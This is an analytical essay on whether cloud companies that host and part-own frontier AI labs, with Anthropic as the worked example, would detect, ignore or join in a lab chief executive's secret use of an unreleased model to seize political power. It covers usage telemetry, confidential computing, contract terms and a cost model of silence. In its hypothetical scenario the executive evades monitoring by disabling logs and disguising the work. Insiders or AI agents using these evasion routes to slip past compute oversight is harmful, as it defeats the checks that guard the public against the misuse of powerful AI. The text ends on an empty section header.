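# Would cloud companies police misuse by insiders at the AI labs they host and part-own?

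## What a compute owner could notice about misuse inside an AI lab

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, do much of their work on chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale and rent them out, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle and SpaceX also rent chips to labs, so "compute owner" here means any company that owns the chips and data centres a lab runs on. A tenant is a customer that runs its own work there. Labs are unusual tenants because compute owners have invested billions of dollars in some of them and resell their models to other businesses. A partner lab is one that rents from a company with that kind of stake in it.

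A cloud company's stake in an AI lab matters because of the risk of insider misuse, in which the lab's leaders or staff use its AI for unauthorised ends, above all to gain power over others. A compute owner is one of the few outsiders that might notice. Whether it would then act, stay silent or join in depends partly on how much there is to notice. No cloud company has publicly caught a partner lab's leaders misusing AI in this way, so any answer has to rest on contracts, incentives and cases that are only partly similar.

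Suppose a lab rents 200,000 AI chips from a hyperscaler that also owns shares in it. The lab's chief executive assigns 20,000 of them to an unreleased model that only she and two aides may use, and she switches off the lab's own logging for it. For six weeks, they use the model to win control of a national legislature for candidates who will be indebted to them. They have it profile voters and donors, draft a different message for each, search election law for weak points and plan how to respond when opponents object. Everyone else at the lab sees the work listed on an internal schedule as "strategy research".

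Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why a chief executive might get away with this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They expect labs to keep their most dangerous systems away from the public and many employees. But they doubt that such limits would bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access by claiming that it makes her more productive or lowers the lab's legal risk. Senior people also have a large say in who gets chips. And once AI systems do the research that staff do now, fewer people will be in a position to see the project and object. The argument is a forecast based on incentives, not on an actual plot, and it concerns AI that beats the best human experts at things like strategy, persuasion and hacking. With a weaker model, the chief executive's project would be less likely to succeed but would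 leave much the same traces in the data centre.

### Usage records and customer content

Those traces include both customer content and usage records, a distinction that cloud companies take seriously. Customer content is what the tenant stores or computes, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), users' prompts, and the model's answers. Usage records are what the compute owner logs to send bills and keep the machines running, such as which chips a tenant used, where, for how long, and with how much traffic.

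*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what compute owners collect. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. The table applies its categories to the scenario.

| Information | Does the compute owner collect it? | What it would show in the scenario |
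|---|---|---|
| Account details: names, payment, log-in locations | Yes | A known customer in good standing |
| Billing data: chips reserved, hours of use | Yes, and the tenant can hardly alter it | The same 200,000 chips as last month |
| Cluster readings: power draw, traffic between machines | Usually | A block of 20,000 chips that stopped training a model and began running one |
| Chip readings: how busy the cores and memory are | Some do | The same change in finer detail |
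| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Yes | Heavy work for almost no outside users |
| Customer content: weights, code, prompts, outputs | Normally no, by design | The plot |

The bill is the least useful sign of misuse, because a lab that reserves its chips for months at a time pays the same whatever it does with them. If the chief executive had instead ordered 20,000 extra chips, the cloud company would have noticed the order, but mostly as a welcome sale.

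The compute owner can use the same records to estimate how much computation the block performed, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of peak speed that real work reaches. For 20,000 chips that each peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 42 days at a third of that peak, the total is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required labs to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about four times this total. That rule would not have covered the project, both because the total is below the threshold and because the chief executive is using a finished model rather than training one.

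Power and network readings reveal more. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. Running a finished model (inference) produces a different pattern, so software can tell the two apart without reading any customer content. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy using only the chips' built-in sensors. Power readings alone may be enough. By September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, had separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from the power draw of a single chip. In April of that year, the review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had concluded that power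 readings could not distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation without other supporting signals.

A monitor with this accuracy, about 98 per cent, would get about 18 jobs wrong each day if it sorted a thousand. Heim and colleagues had already warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in a working data centre, where a false alarm could put an innocent customer in front of a regulator. But better accuracy would not help the compute owner detect misuse in this case. Even a perfect classifier would correctly label the work on the chief executive's 20,000 chips as inference without showing what the inference was for.

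### An authorised user doing ordinary-looking work

Anomalous use is a pattern in usage records that the tenant's known business does not explain. Such patterns are hard to identify at a frontier lab because its known business explains nearly everything. Labs already run new models in-house for months before releasing them to the public, as Forethought notes. Staff test the models, write code with them and use them to produce training data for the next model. Any of these uses could explain why a block of chips is running an unreleased model only for internal users. An engineer at the hyperscaler who noticed the switch from training to inference would most likely guess that a product launch was coming.

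The usual security alarms would not go off either. Cloud security teams mostly look for people who shouldn't have access, such as someone with a stolen password, a customer with a fake identity, or an intruder who mines cryptocurrency on another firm's machines. The chief executive has a valid account and a paid bill, so she would pass every test that the compute owner applies to a log-in.

If the hyperscaler's staff could read the prompts, which would go against all normal practice, it would help a great deal with crude cases, such as a request for a plan to bribe election officials, but less with the rest. Forethought points out that some misuse of this kind borders on legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. For example, a lab's policy team might well ask for a memo on gaps in election law. The study therefore recommends that labs log the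 use of their systems and review it together with the user's role and duties. The lab is best placed to keep such logs, but in the scenario the chief executive has switched them off. To reconstruct them, a compute owner would need the prompts, the names behind the accounts and some idea of each person's job.

A cloud company might know more about a lab it has invested in than about an ordinary customer. The US Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes what the cloud companies learn. Depending on the terms, this can include technical information about models and how the lab develops them, the lab's finances, and its customers' usage and revenue. Engineers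 from one company may work inside the other. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

A cloud company that only rents chips to a lab might see that 20,000 of them are doing inference. One that has also invested in the lab can compare that with the lab's revenue and release plans, and see that a tenth of the lab's computing power earns nothing and belongs to no product anyone has mentioned. An engineer on secondment might hear people at the lab complain about a project nobody will discuss. But somebody has to combine this information, and the engineers who watch power draw do not normally read the lab's accounts, nor do the people who manage the shareholding look at network traffic. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study said publicly that separate teams decided on its investment and negotiated the lab's cloud spending. If knowledge is divided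 the same way, a company could hold all the evidence without any one employee having seen all of it.

### Encryption and rival clouds

Two developments further limit what a compute owner can see. The first is a technology called confidential computing. Cloud companies have long encrypted data while it sits on a disk or travels over a network, but a chip has to decrypt data to compute with it, and at that moment whoever controls the machine could in principle copy it from memory. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where the compute owner's own software can't read it. The hardware can also issue a signed statement about the program inside. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 chip and server processors from AMD and Intel included such a feature, though they thought its use for checking AI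 work was still unproven in production.

In the scenario, confidential computing would hide the prompts and the weights from the compute owner, but not the power draw, the hours of use or the volume of traffic. This ordinarily makes little difference, since the compute owner had promised not to read the prompts anyway. But if somebody suspects misuse, the encryption may prevent the compute owner from inspecting what the machines were doing, which it could otherwise do under a court order.

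*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a tenant could use the same hardware to prove specific facts about its work to a compute owner or a regulator while keeping everything else private. This might suit a lab that wants to show it ran a particular safety test. It is harder to see how it would expose misuse by the chief executive, because the tenant decides which facts to prove and nobody knows how to write a program that certifies that no political scheming is taking place.

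AI labs now rent from several clouds at once. In November 2025 Anthropic, already part-owned by Amazon and Google, agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to The Information's *Microsoft, Nvidia Invest in Anthropic* (2025). Each compute owner therefore sees only part of a lab's work. If training drops off at one provider, the lab may have moved it to another, and a project that would look strange beside all of the lab's work may look ordinary to a provider that sees only a third of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that software gets worse at recognising training when a customer spreads it over several providers, and that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among others.

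Heim and colleagues were fairly unworried that a lab could hide a training run by splitting it among providers. They argued that a new generation of models tends to need about ten times the computation of the last. To keep a next-generation run below a reporting threshold set just above today's models, a lab would therefore have to divide it among more than ten providers, and hardly that many exist. They also proposed that providers share information in a way that protects customers' privacy, though they noted that antitrust law might prevent this. Their arithmetic is sound for training runs, but it doesn't apply to a chief executive who needs only a tenth of one lab's chips to run an existing model.

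### The fear that runs the other way

Labs have their own reasons to limit what compute owners can see. A chip that runs a model must hold at least part of its weights, and anyone at the data centre who extracted a full set would have stolen the lab's main asset. Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, raised this concern about Anthropic, whose Claude models run in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team inside one of the three cloud companies, backed by a senior executive, could access the machines and extract the weights. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

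Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company held cloud data centres to the same standard as everywhere else it ran its models. Holden Karnofsky, also speaking for Anthropic's side, answered that the policy left this threat out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would agree to such theft, at least until AI became far more capable than it was in November 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the rewrite its most significant update yet. The dispute over wording therefore concerns an older text, though the worry does not depend on the wording.

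The remedies for theft by a compute owner all reduce what that owner can see. Amazon says its Nitro servers give no employee, however senior, a way to access customer data. Habryka points to a paper in which Anthropic described what it would take to protect a model even from people with physical access to the hardware. A lab with all of these protections would be well guarded against theft by the compute owner, but they would also help hide a chief executive's private project from that owner.

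### Four jobs for a compute owner, and a suspect who runs the customer

Heim and colleagues think compute owners could do a lot of good despite these limits. Governments already rely on private firms for this kind of help. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks keep records and query unusual payments. They propose four roles for compute owners. Securers protect models and data from theft, record keepers preserve information about who used what, verifiers check a customer's statements against measurements, and enforcers restrict or withdraw computing power when a customer breaks the rules. The proposal is mainly aimed at labs that evade regulation. Insider misuse is harder to handle because the culprit may be harming the lab as well as using it, yet she is the one who speaks on its behalf.

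Security is the least useful safeguard against a chief executive who misuses an unreleased model. Locks, firewalls and access controls keep outsiders away from the model, which she wants too. They would help against a junior employee who copied it without permission, but they would help against her only if the lab had already required several people to consent before anyone, whatever their rank, could use such a model.

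Record keeping is much more reliable. The billing system logs the 20,000 chips whether or not anyone is suspicious, and the tenant has almost no way to change the entries afterwards. The records would not have stopped the project, but a board member or prosecutor could use them a year later to establish when the block changed its work and for how long, and to rebut a chief executive who claimed that the project never existed.

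Whether verification catches a lie depends on what the lie is about. In the procedure that Heim and colleagues sketch, the customer declares how it plans to use a large block of chips, software checks the declaration against usage records, and staff follow up where the two match poorly. This would catch a lab that declared inference but trained a giant model. It would miss a chief executive who misused the lab's models if her office declared internal inference for research, because the usage records would match. The compute owner could learn more by asking someone who does not answer to her, such as an independent director, but only if that director has the authority to demand a real answer.

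Compute owners can act against misuse, but rather clumsily. They routinely cut off accounts, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible. To block one particular model, they would need to see customer content, which they cannot do at present. If the hyperscaler switched off the 20,000 chips, the chief executive could move her model to 20,000 others within hours. To be sure of stopping her, the hyperscaler would have to shut down the whole lab, and the hospitals, banks and programmers that use the lab's products would lose them. It would also need a suspension right, which is a contract term that lets it cut off a tenant, and good enough evidence to invoke it.

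The proposal acknowledges a weakness in cases where the compute owner and the lab are close partners. Both make money from rapid progress, which it says gives them "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". It suggests outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules that keep the two companies sufficiently independent of each other. The compute owner would also report to a regulator. At present, no clear duty obliges a compute owner even to investigate, so its own management largely decides what it does with its four possible jobs.

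### Acting, silence and joining in

A compute owner that suspects misuse can respond in several ways. The mildest is to ask the lab privately what the 20,000 chips are doing, much as a bank asks a client about an unusual transfer. This is easy to do, but who receives the question matters a great deal, because sending it to the chief executive's office mainly warns her. A firmer response is to ask the lab's board or demand evidence. The compute owner can also report what it has seen to the authorities, and it can slow the suspect work or reduce the lab's chips while it waits for an answer. The most severe response is to cut the lab off, which stops the project along with everything else the lab does on those machines.

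The clearest case of silence is when people at the compute owner notice something, suspect what it means and do nothing. Choosing not to look also counts. A hyperscaler might decline to compare its usage records with the lab's accounts, or tell its engineers that what partner labs do with their chips is none of their concern. A failure to notice should count as silence only if the company had a reason to check and a lawful way to do so, but did not check. Some cases are still hard to judge, because respect for a customer's privacy is an honest reason for not looking, and it is also what a company would cite if it preferred not to find out.

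A hyperscaler joins in when someone there knows of the misuse and either helps with it or accepts a share of the gains. Helping could mean finding the lab's chief executive another 10,000 chips, keeping inquisitive engineers away from the block of chips, or describing the block falsely to a regulator. An executive at the hyperscaler also joins in if he learns of the plan, says nothing, and lets the chief executive know that he hopes the new legislature will be generous with permits for data centres. A shareholder that profits from a lab's misdeeds without anyone there having heard of them has not joined in, and rent for chips does not count as a share of the gains.

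## Anthropic's cloud investors and what acting would cost them

A cloud company that suspected a lab's chief executive of misuse would want to know what it could lose by confronting her. Outsiders long had to guess, because labs and cloud companies keep their contracts private. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public. US law requires a company to describe its owners and main contracts before such a sale, so Anthropic had to publish what it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft and how it divides ownership and votes. Anthropic is a useful example because its terms are public, not because of any known misuse there.

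Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the first version of the filing, dated 26 October. The company revised it several times before the final prospectus of 19 November, and some figures changed. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week.

### Shares without votes

According to the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the holdings at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that its banks had bought 147 million extra shares, which dilutes both stakes slightly. Microsoft has invested far less. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft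 hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, records that it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. It also bought $1 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

Amazon has more at stake than its 14.6 per cent of Anthropic. It had earlier lent the company money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the notes at $6.2 billion, convertible at about $3.37 a share into 1.84 billion shares. But the contract caps Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent, so Amazon could receive only 293 million of those shares at the offering. The rest remain notes until there is room under the cap, and at the offer price they are worth about another $128 billion. If all of them converted, Amazon would own 23.6 per cent of the company.

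Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic although its cap is 12 per cent, probably because the cap counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which makes the same holding a smaller percentage of the total. Google's cap is 14.99 per cent. Each investor can waive its own cap, but Amazon chose not to.

Both companies hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but give them no vote on how Anthropic is run, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the general vote through a single special share. That vote elects only three of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

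Amazon cannot threaten to vote against Anthropic's chief executive, as an ordinary investor with a seventh of a company could. It can only complain to the board, where the trust's four directors are in the majority, or sell its shares. If it sold because of something its engineers had noticed in the data centre, it would risk a charge of insider trading.

The lack of votes also makes these ties less conspicuous. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that a prospectus's sections on principal holders and related-party dealings cover holders of voting stock, so they leave out Anthropic's largest relationships. The prospectus describes those relationships elsewhere, but someone who checked only these sections, the usual place to look for conflicts of interest, would miss them.

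### Rent, fees and promised money

Even without shares, the three cloud companies would have a large financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic has made a minimum-spend commitment to each of them, promising to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the sums from the amendment of 2 November. The final prospectus raised Microsoft's from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than it committed to spend with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

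| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic at the offer price | $161bn, plus $128bn in unconverted notes | $147bn | $1bn bought at the offering, besides earlier investment |
| Minimum spend | $110.0bn | $121.3bn | $47.2bn |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $11bn | $16.5bn | About $7bn |
| Yearly sum as a share of the cloud company's revenue | 1.5% | 4.1% | About 2% |
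| Sells rival AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These sums are huge, but each hyperscaler could survive without them. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon would lose about 1.5 per cent of its yearly revenue. Amazon could also rent the chips to somebody else. The loss would be more painful for the managers of its cloud division, because Sean calculates that Anthropic accounts for about 19 per cent of the business the division has signed but not yet delivered.

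Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models, and many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with one of them. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that such sales made up 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 11 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in those nine months, so roughly $14.6 billion came through the three clouds. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic would lose its fees on these sales and would have to explain the outage to its own customers.

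*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions on which Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic more money. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google originally offered up to $20 billion, and $10 billion of that remains after its purchase at the offering. To draw on it, Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain computing contracts and hit revenue targets, and Google can postpone the funding that depends on revenue. The exact targets are blacked out in the published contracts, as are the units in which Amazon measures capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

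Investors who pay in stages can usually threaten to stop, but the known conditions on the $25 billion that Amazon and Google could still invest in Anthropic concern chips and revenue. Anthropic would still meet them all if a chief executive misused a model while sales grew, and her project might even help because it would use computing capacity. A threat to withhold the money would be weak anyway, because Anthropic could do without it. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

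OpenAI has similar ties to cloud companies, and Microsoft is its largest partner. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the new company and that OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI less than a week later, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion. Amazon and Microsoft have therefore backed both labs. If a scandal at one lab drove customers to the other, they would recover part of their losses, so acting would cost them a little less than their stake in either lab suggests.

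### A mistaken cut-off could free the tenant

Anthropic cannot easily leave its three large cloud contracts. Zinner reports that it can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but it cannot end the contracts because demand has fallen. Its contracts with SpaceX are looser, since either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

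These exit terms could make a false alarm expensive for Amazon. If Amazon wrongly suspected Anthropic's leaders and cut off the lab's access to its chips, Anthropic could plausibly say that Amazon had broken the contract by not supplying the computing power it was paying for. If the cut-off lasted and a court agreed, Anthropic could cancel the rest of its $110 billion commitment. It might also sue for lost sales.

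This is an inference from the exit terms, and the contracts could show that it is wrong. Rijo lists 33 exhibits to the first filing, including financing agreements, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud-hosting contract. The hosting contracts may well include a suspension right that protects a supplier who acts on a reasonable but mistaken suspicion. In that case, Anthropic might have to keep making the minimum payments while the machines were off, and it would bear the risk instead of the supplier.

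The word "uncured" also matters because a supplier normally gets some time to fix a breach, so Amazon could probably suspend service for a day or two and keep its contract. This makes a short pause less risky for Amazon than a long shutdown, but a short pause would do little to stop a chief executive who can move her model to other machines.

A cloud company that cut Anthropic off would probably lose more through the fall in value of its stake than through lost rent. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the lab's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If Claude were unavailable for a week, some would move to a rival and stay there, and Anthropic's share price would fall. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's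 private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, chiefly through Anthropic. A fall in the lab's value would reverse some of that gain.

### What the clouds did when the Pentagon acted

In early 2026 the US government gave the three companies a reason to drop Anthropic. The lab had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by ordering all US contractors to stop any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to the law firm BCLP, which supported Anthropic's side in court. In the first week of March the Pentagon formally labelled the lab a supply chain risk. heise's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position* notes that only foreign companies such as Huawei had received that label before.

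Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the US military. If they had followed Hegseth's order literally, they would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic and stop reselling Claude. O'Brien and Toropin warned in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) that the designation could force other contractors to stop using Claude. But the formal notice was narrower than the order. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

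The cloud companies read the rule narrowly. Microsoft was the first to respond, saying a day after Anthropic received the notice that its lawyers had studied the rule and that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Google and Amazon said much the same on the Friday, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the products in which Claude stayed available, including Microsoft's office software, its programming site GitHub and the model marketplaces of all three companies.

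Anthropic sued. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* reports that Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft filed briefs supporting the company, although some may have done so through trade associations. By late April, a district court in California had suspended one of the two designations and the government had appealed. Anthropic was challenging the other designation in Washington.

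The three companies stopped only what the formal notice covered. They acted quickly and on legal advice, with one of their most important customers on the other side. If they approached insider misuse the same way, they would want a clear legal ground before cutting off a partner lab, and an odd pattern in usage records would not provide one.

The comparison is limited because the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic allowed too little use of its models. The cloud companies could publicly defend their partner on a respectable principle, and any of them might fear the same treatment one day. A company with evidence that a lab's chief executive was manipulating elections would have no such principle to appeal to. The dispute is decent evidence that these companies don't abandon a partner lightly, but it is little evidence of whether they would hide a partner's crime.

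### When silence is cheaper than acting

A simple rule shows how the costs combine for a hypothetical compute owner that cares only about its own money and must either cut off the lab or say nothing. The values in the table are invented, but roughly scaled to Anthropic's size.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cost of acting | $21bn |
| q | Chance that the suspicion is right | To be worked out |
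| d | Chance that the owner's silence comes to light | 0.5 |
| F | The owner's loss if it does | $60bn |
| s | Chance that the misuse succeeds if nobody opposes it | 0.1 |
| H | The owner's own loss if it succeeds | $500bn |

If the suspicion is wrong, silence costs nothing. If it is right, the owner can lose in two ways. The public may learn that it knew and kept quiet, which costs dF on average, or the misuse may succeed and damage the owner along with everyone else, which costs sH. Acting costs A whether the suspicion is right or wrong, and the rule assumes that it stops the misuse. Silence is therefore cheaper when

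q(dF + sH) < A.

The figure for A assumes that the owner holds 12 per cent of a lab worth $1.75 trillion, somewhat more than the $1.5 trillion that Lichtenberg gives for Anthropic at the offering. That stake is worth $210 billion, and a 10 per cent fall in the lab's share price would cost the owner $21 billion. F stands for fines, lawsuits and lost contracts. H is large because a small group that controlled a legislature could tax, break up or take over a data-centre business as it liked.

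With these values, dF is $30 billion and sH is $50 billion, so staying silent about real misuse costs $80 billion on average. Dividing 21 by 80 gives about 26 per cent. An owner saves money by staying silent if it thinks the suspicion is less likely than that to be true.

Usage records alone would rarely make an owner that confident. An engineer who saw only the switch from training to inference might put the chance of a plot well below 1 per cent. An investor that also knew the lab's accounts and release plans might put it higher, but would probably still need a witness or a document to get past 26 per cent.

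The threshold moves a great deal when the guesses change.

| Change to the example | Silence is cheaper below |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The share price would fall by 3% instead of 10% | 8% |
| The chance that silence comes to light is 0.1 | 38% |
| The chance that the misuse succeeds is 0.01 | 60% |
| The owner loses nothing if the misuse succeeds | 70% |
| Silence is unlikely to come to light (0.1) and the misuse unlikely to succeed (0.01) | 100%: silence is always cheaper |

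The last row is worrying because it may be the most realistic for today's models. If an owner believes that a plot would probably fail and that nobody would ever learn what its engineers had noticed, cutting off the lab would not be worth the money, even if the owner were certain of the misuse. A whistleblower scheme or a duty to keep records would raise d, making silence more expensive even if nobody at the company became more public-spirited.

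The rule also assumes that a mistaken cut-off costs the owner no more than a justified one, but the exit terms make this doubtful. Let B be the extra cost of a mistaken cut-off, mainly rent that the wronged tenant no longer has to pay. The expected cost of acting is then A + (1 − q)B, and the threshold becomes (A + B) divided by (dF + sH + B). If B is $20 billion, the threshold rises from 26 to 41 per cent. B is much smaller than the $110 billion commitment because the owner saves the cost of serving the tenant and can rent the chips to others. When chips are scarce, B might be close to zero.

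### Asking a question first

A hyperscaler can question the lab privately before deciding whether to cut it off. Suppose asking costs $0.1 billion in staff time, legal advice and bad feeling, and would stop any real misuse. The same division gives a threshold of 0.1/80, or roughly 0.1 per cent. On these figures, the hyperscaler should ask about almost anything it can't explain, including blocks of chips whose use is very probably innocent.

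The owner has to ask someone independent, though, because a question to the chief executive's office would warn her. If the misuse is real and the warning raises her chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, it costs the owner an extra $25 billion on average, whereas a question that reaches someone independent saves the owner $80 billion. However strong the suspicion is, an inquiry is worth making only if it has at least about a one in four chance of reaching such a person.

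At a company like Anthropic, the natural people to ask about suspected misuse are the directors whom the trust elects, since they don't owe their seats to the founders. But a cloud company usually deals with the lab employees who buy chips and negotiate contracts, and they report to the chief executive. An account manager who sent them an informal email about her suspicions would warn the suspect and leave written proof that her company knew.

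### When joining in would pay

A company that joins in takes a share of the winnings, so it needs a different condition. Let G be its gain if the misuse succeeds with its help and s′ the chance of that. Let F′ be its loss if its part comes to light and d′ the chance of that. For a company that already knows the misuse is real, joining in beats acting when

s′G − d′F′ > −A.

Helping the insiders would have to leave the company better off than either staying silent or acting against them. In the example, silence costs an informed company $80 billion and acting costs it $21 billion, so acting is the harder alternative to beat. Being exposed as an accomplice would be expensive, because executives could go to prison and governments would cancel their contracts. If exposure costs $200 billion and has a 0.5 chance of happening, and the company's help doubles the chance of success to 0.2, the company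 would need to gain more than $395 billion from success to come out ahead.

That price would be absurd for quicker building permits, but less so for a lasting monopoly on a large country's computing power, which a group that controlled the state could grant. Success would also protect the accomplices, because the plotters would choose the prosecutors. Joining in therefore makes financial sense only when the plot is very ambitious and likely to work, which rules out most of the schemes a lab's leaders could attempt with a mediocre model.

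### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is harm to anyone but the compute owner, because H includes only what the owner would lose if the misuse succeeded. Citizens deprived of a fair election would lose far more, but their losses count only if the owner cares about them or a law makes the owner pay for them. An owner can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still make a terrible choice for the public.

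The rule also treats a company as one person. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the Anthropic account would bear much of the cost of acting and almost none of the $500 billion. An engineer who dislikes what he sees may not care about the share price, and he can go to a newspaper. Executives may worry less about a fine that shareholders pay than about going to prison themselves. The rule also ignores the fact that some executives would refuse to tolerate a plot against a legislature, whatever the cost.

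Each cloud company also has some reason to wait for another to act first. If Amazon exposed a plot at a lab that Google also part-owns, Google would share the benefit without angering the lab. But a private project may run on only one company's machines. If that company waited for the others to act, it would wait indefinitely, because they would have nothing to notice.

Anthropic says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic is pursuing, so it would win back some of what it lost by cutting Anthropic off, which lowers A. Competition also makes a cloud company's accusation less believable, because Anthropic could reply that a rival was trying to sabotage it. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into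 these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

Finally, the numbers depend on each other and change over time. A group that has won control of a state can suppress the evidence, so a company's silence is least likely to be exposed when the misuse has done the most harm. Waiting usually brings better evidence, so a company has good reason not to act on the first odd reading. But in the scenario the whole project takes six weeks, and the company's lawyers could easily spend that long deciding whether they are allowed to look.

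### Why a large shareholder might act anyway

There is a serious argument that cloud companies that invest in a lab would guard against misuse better than those that only rent it computing power, because they have more to lose from a rogue executive. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic will pay it for computing over ten years, and Amazon has to run data centres to earn those payments. A provider with no shares might not care how a lab's executive uses its chips, but Amazon owns a large part of what she would put at risk by misusing them.

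The misuse also takes money directly from shareholders. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At a lab with bills that size, a chief executive who took a tenth of the computing power for six weeks would be using about $450 million of the company's resources for herself. Investors have removed executives for much less. If she were caught later, the lab could lose its customers, its licence to operate in some countries and many of its staff.

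This argument is convincing that an owner would want to stop the misuse. It is weaker on how the owner would do so, since Amazon and Google have no votes with which to remove anybody. It also doesn't show that they would tell the public or the authorities. If news of the plot halved the lab's value, an owner with a $210 billion stake would lose $105 billion, whether a newspaper or the owner broke the news. Going to the police would make that loss certain, whereas the owner might avoid it by staying silent.

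A larger stake therefore makes a quiet solution more attractive to the owner. It would take its evidence to a few independent directors and ask them to deal with the matter privately. The project on the 20,000 chips would end, the board would announce that the chief executive was leaving for family reasons, and the candidates she had helped would keep their seats.

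## Amazon and Parler, Microsoft and Storm-2139: action against small users

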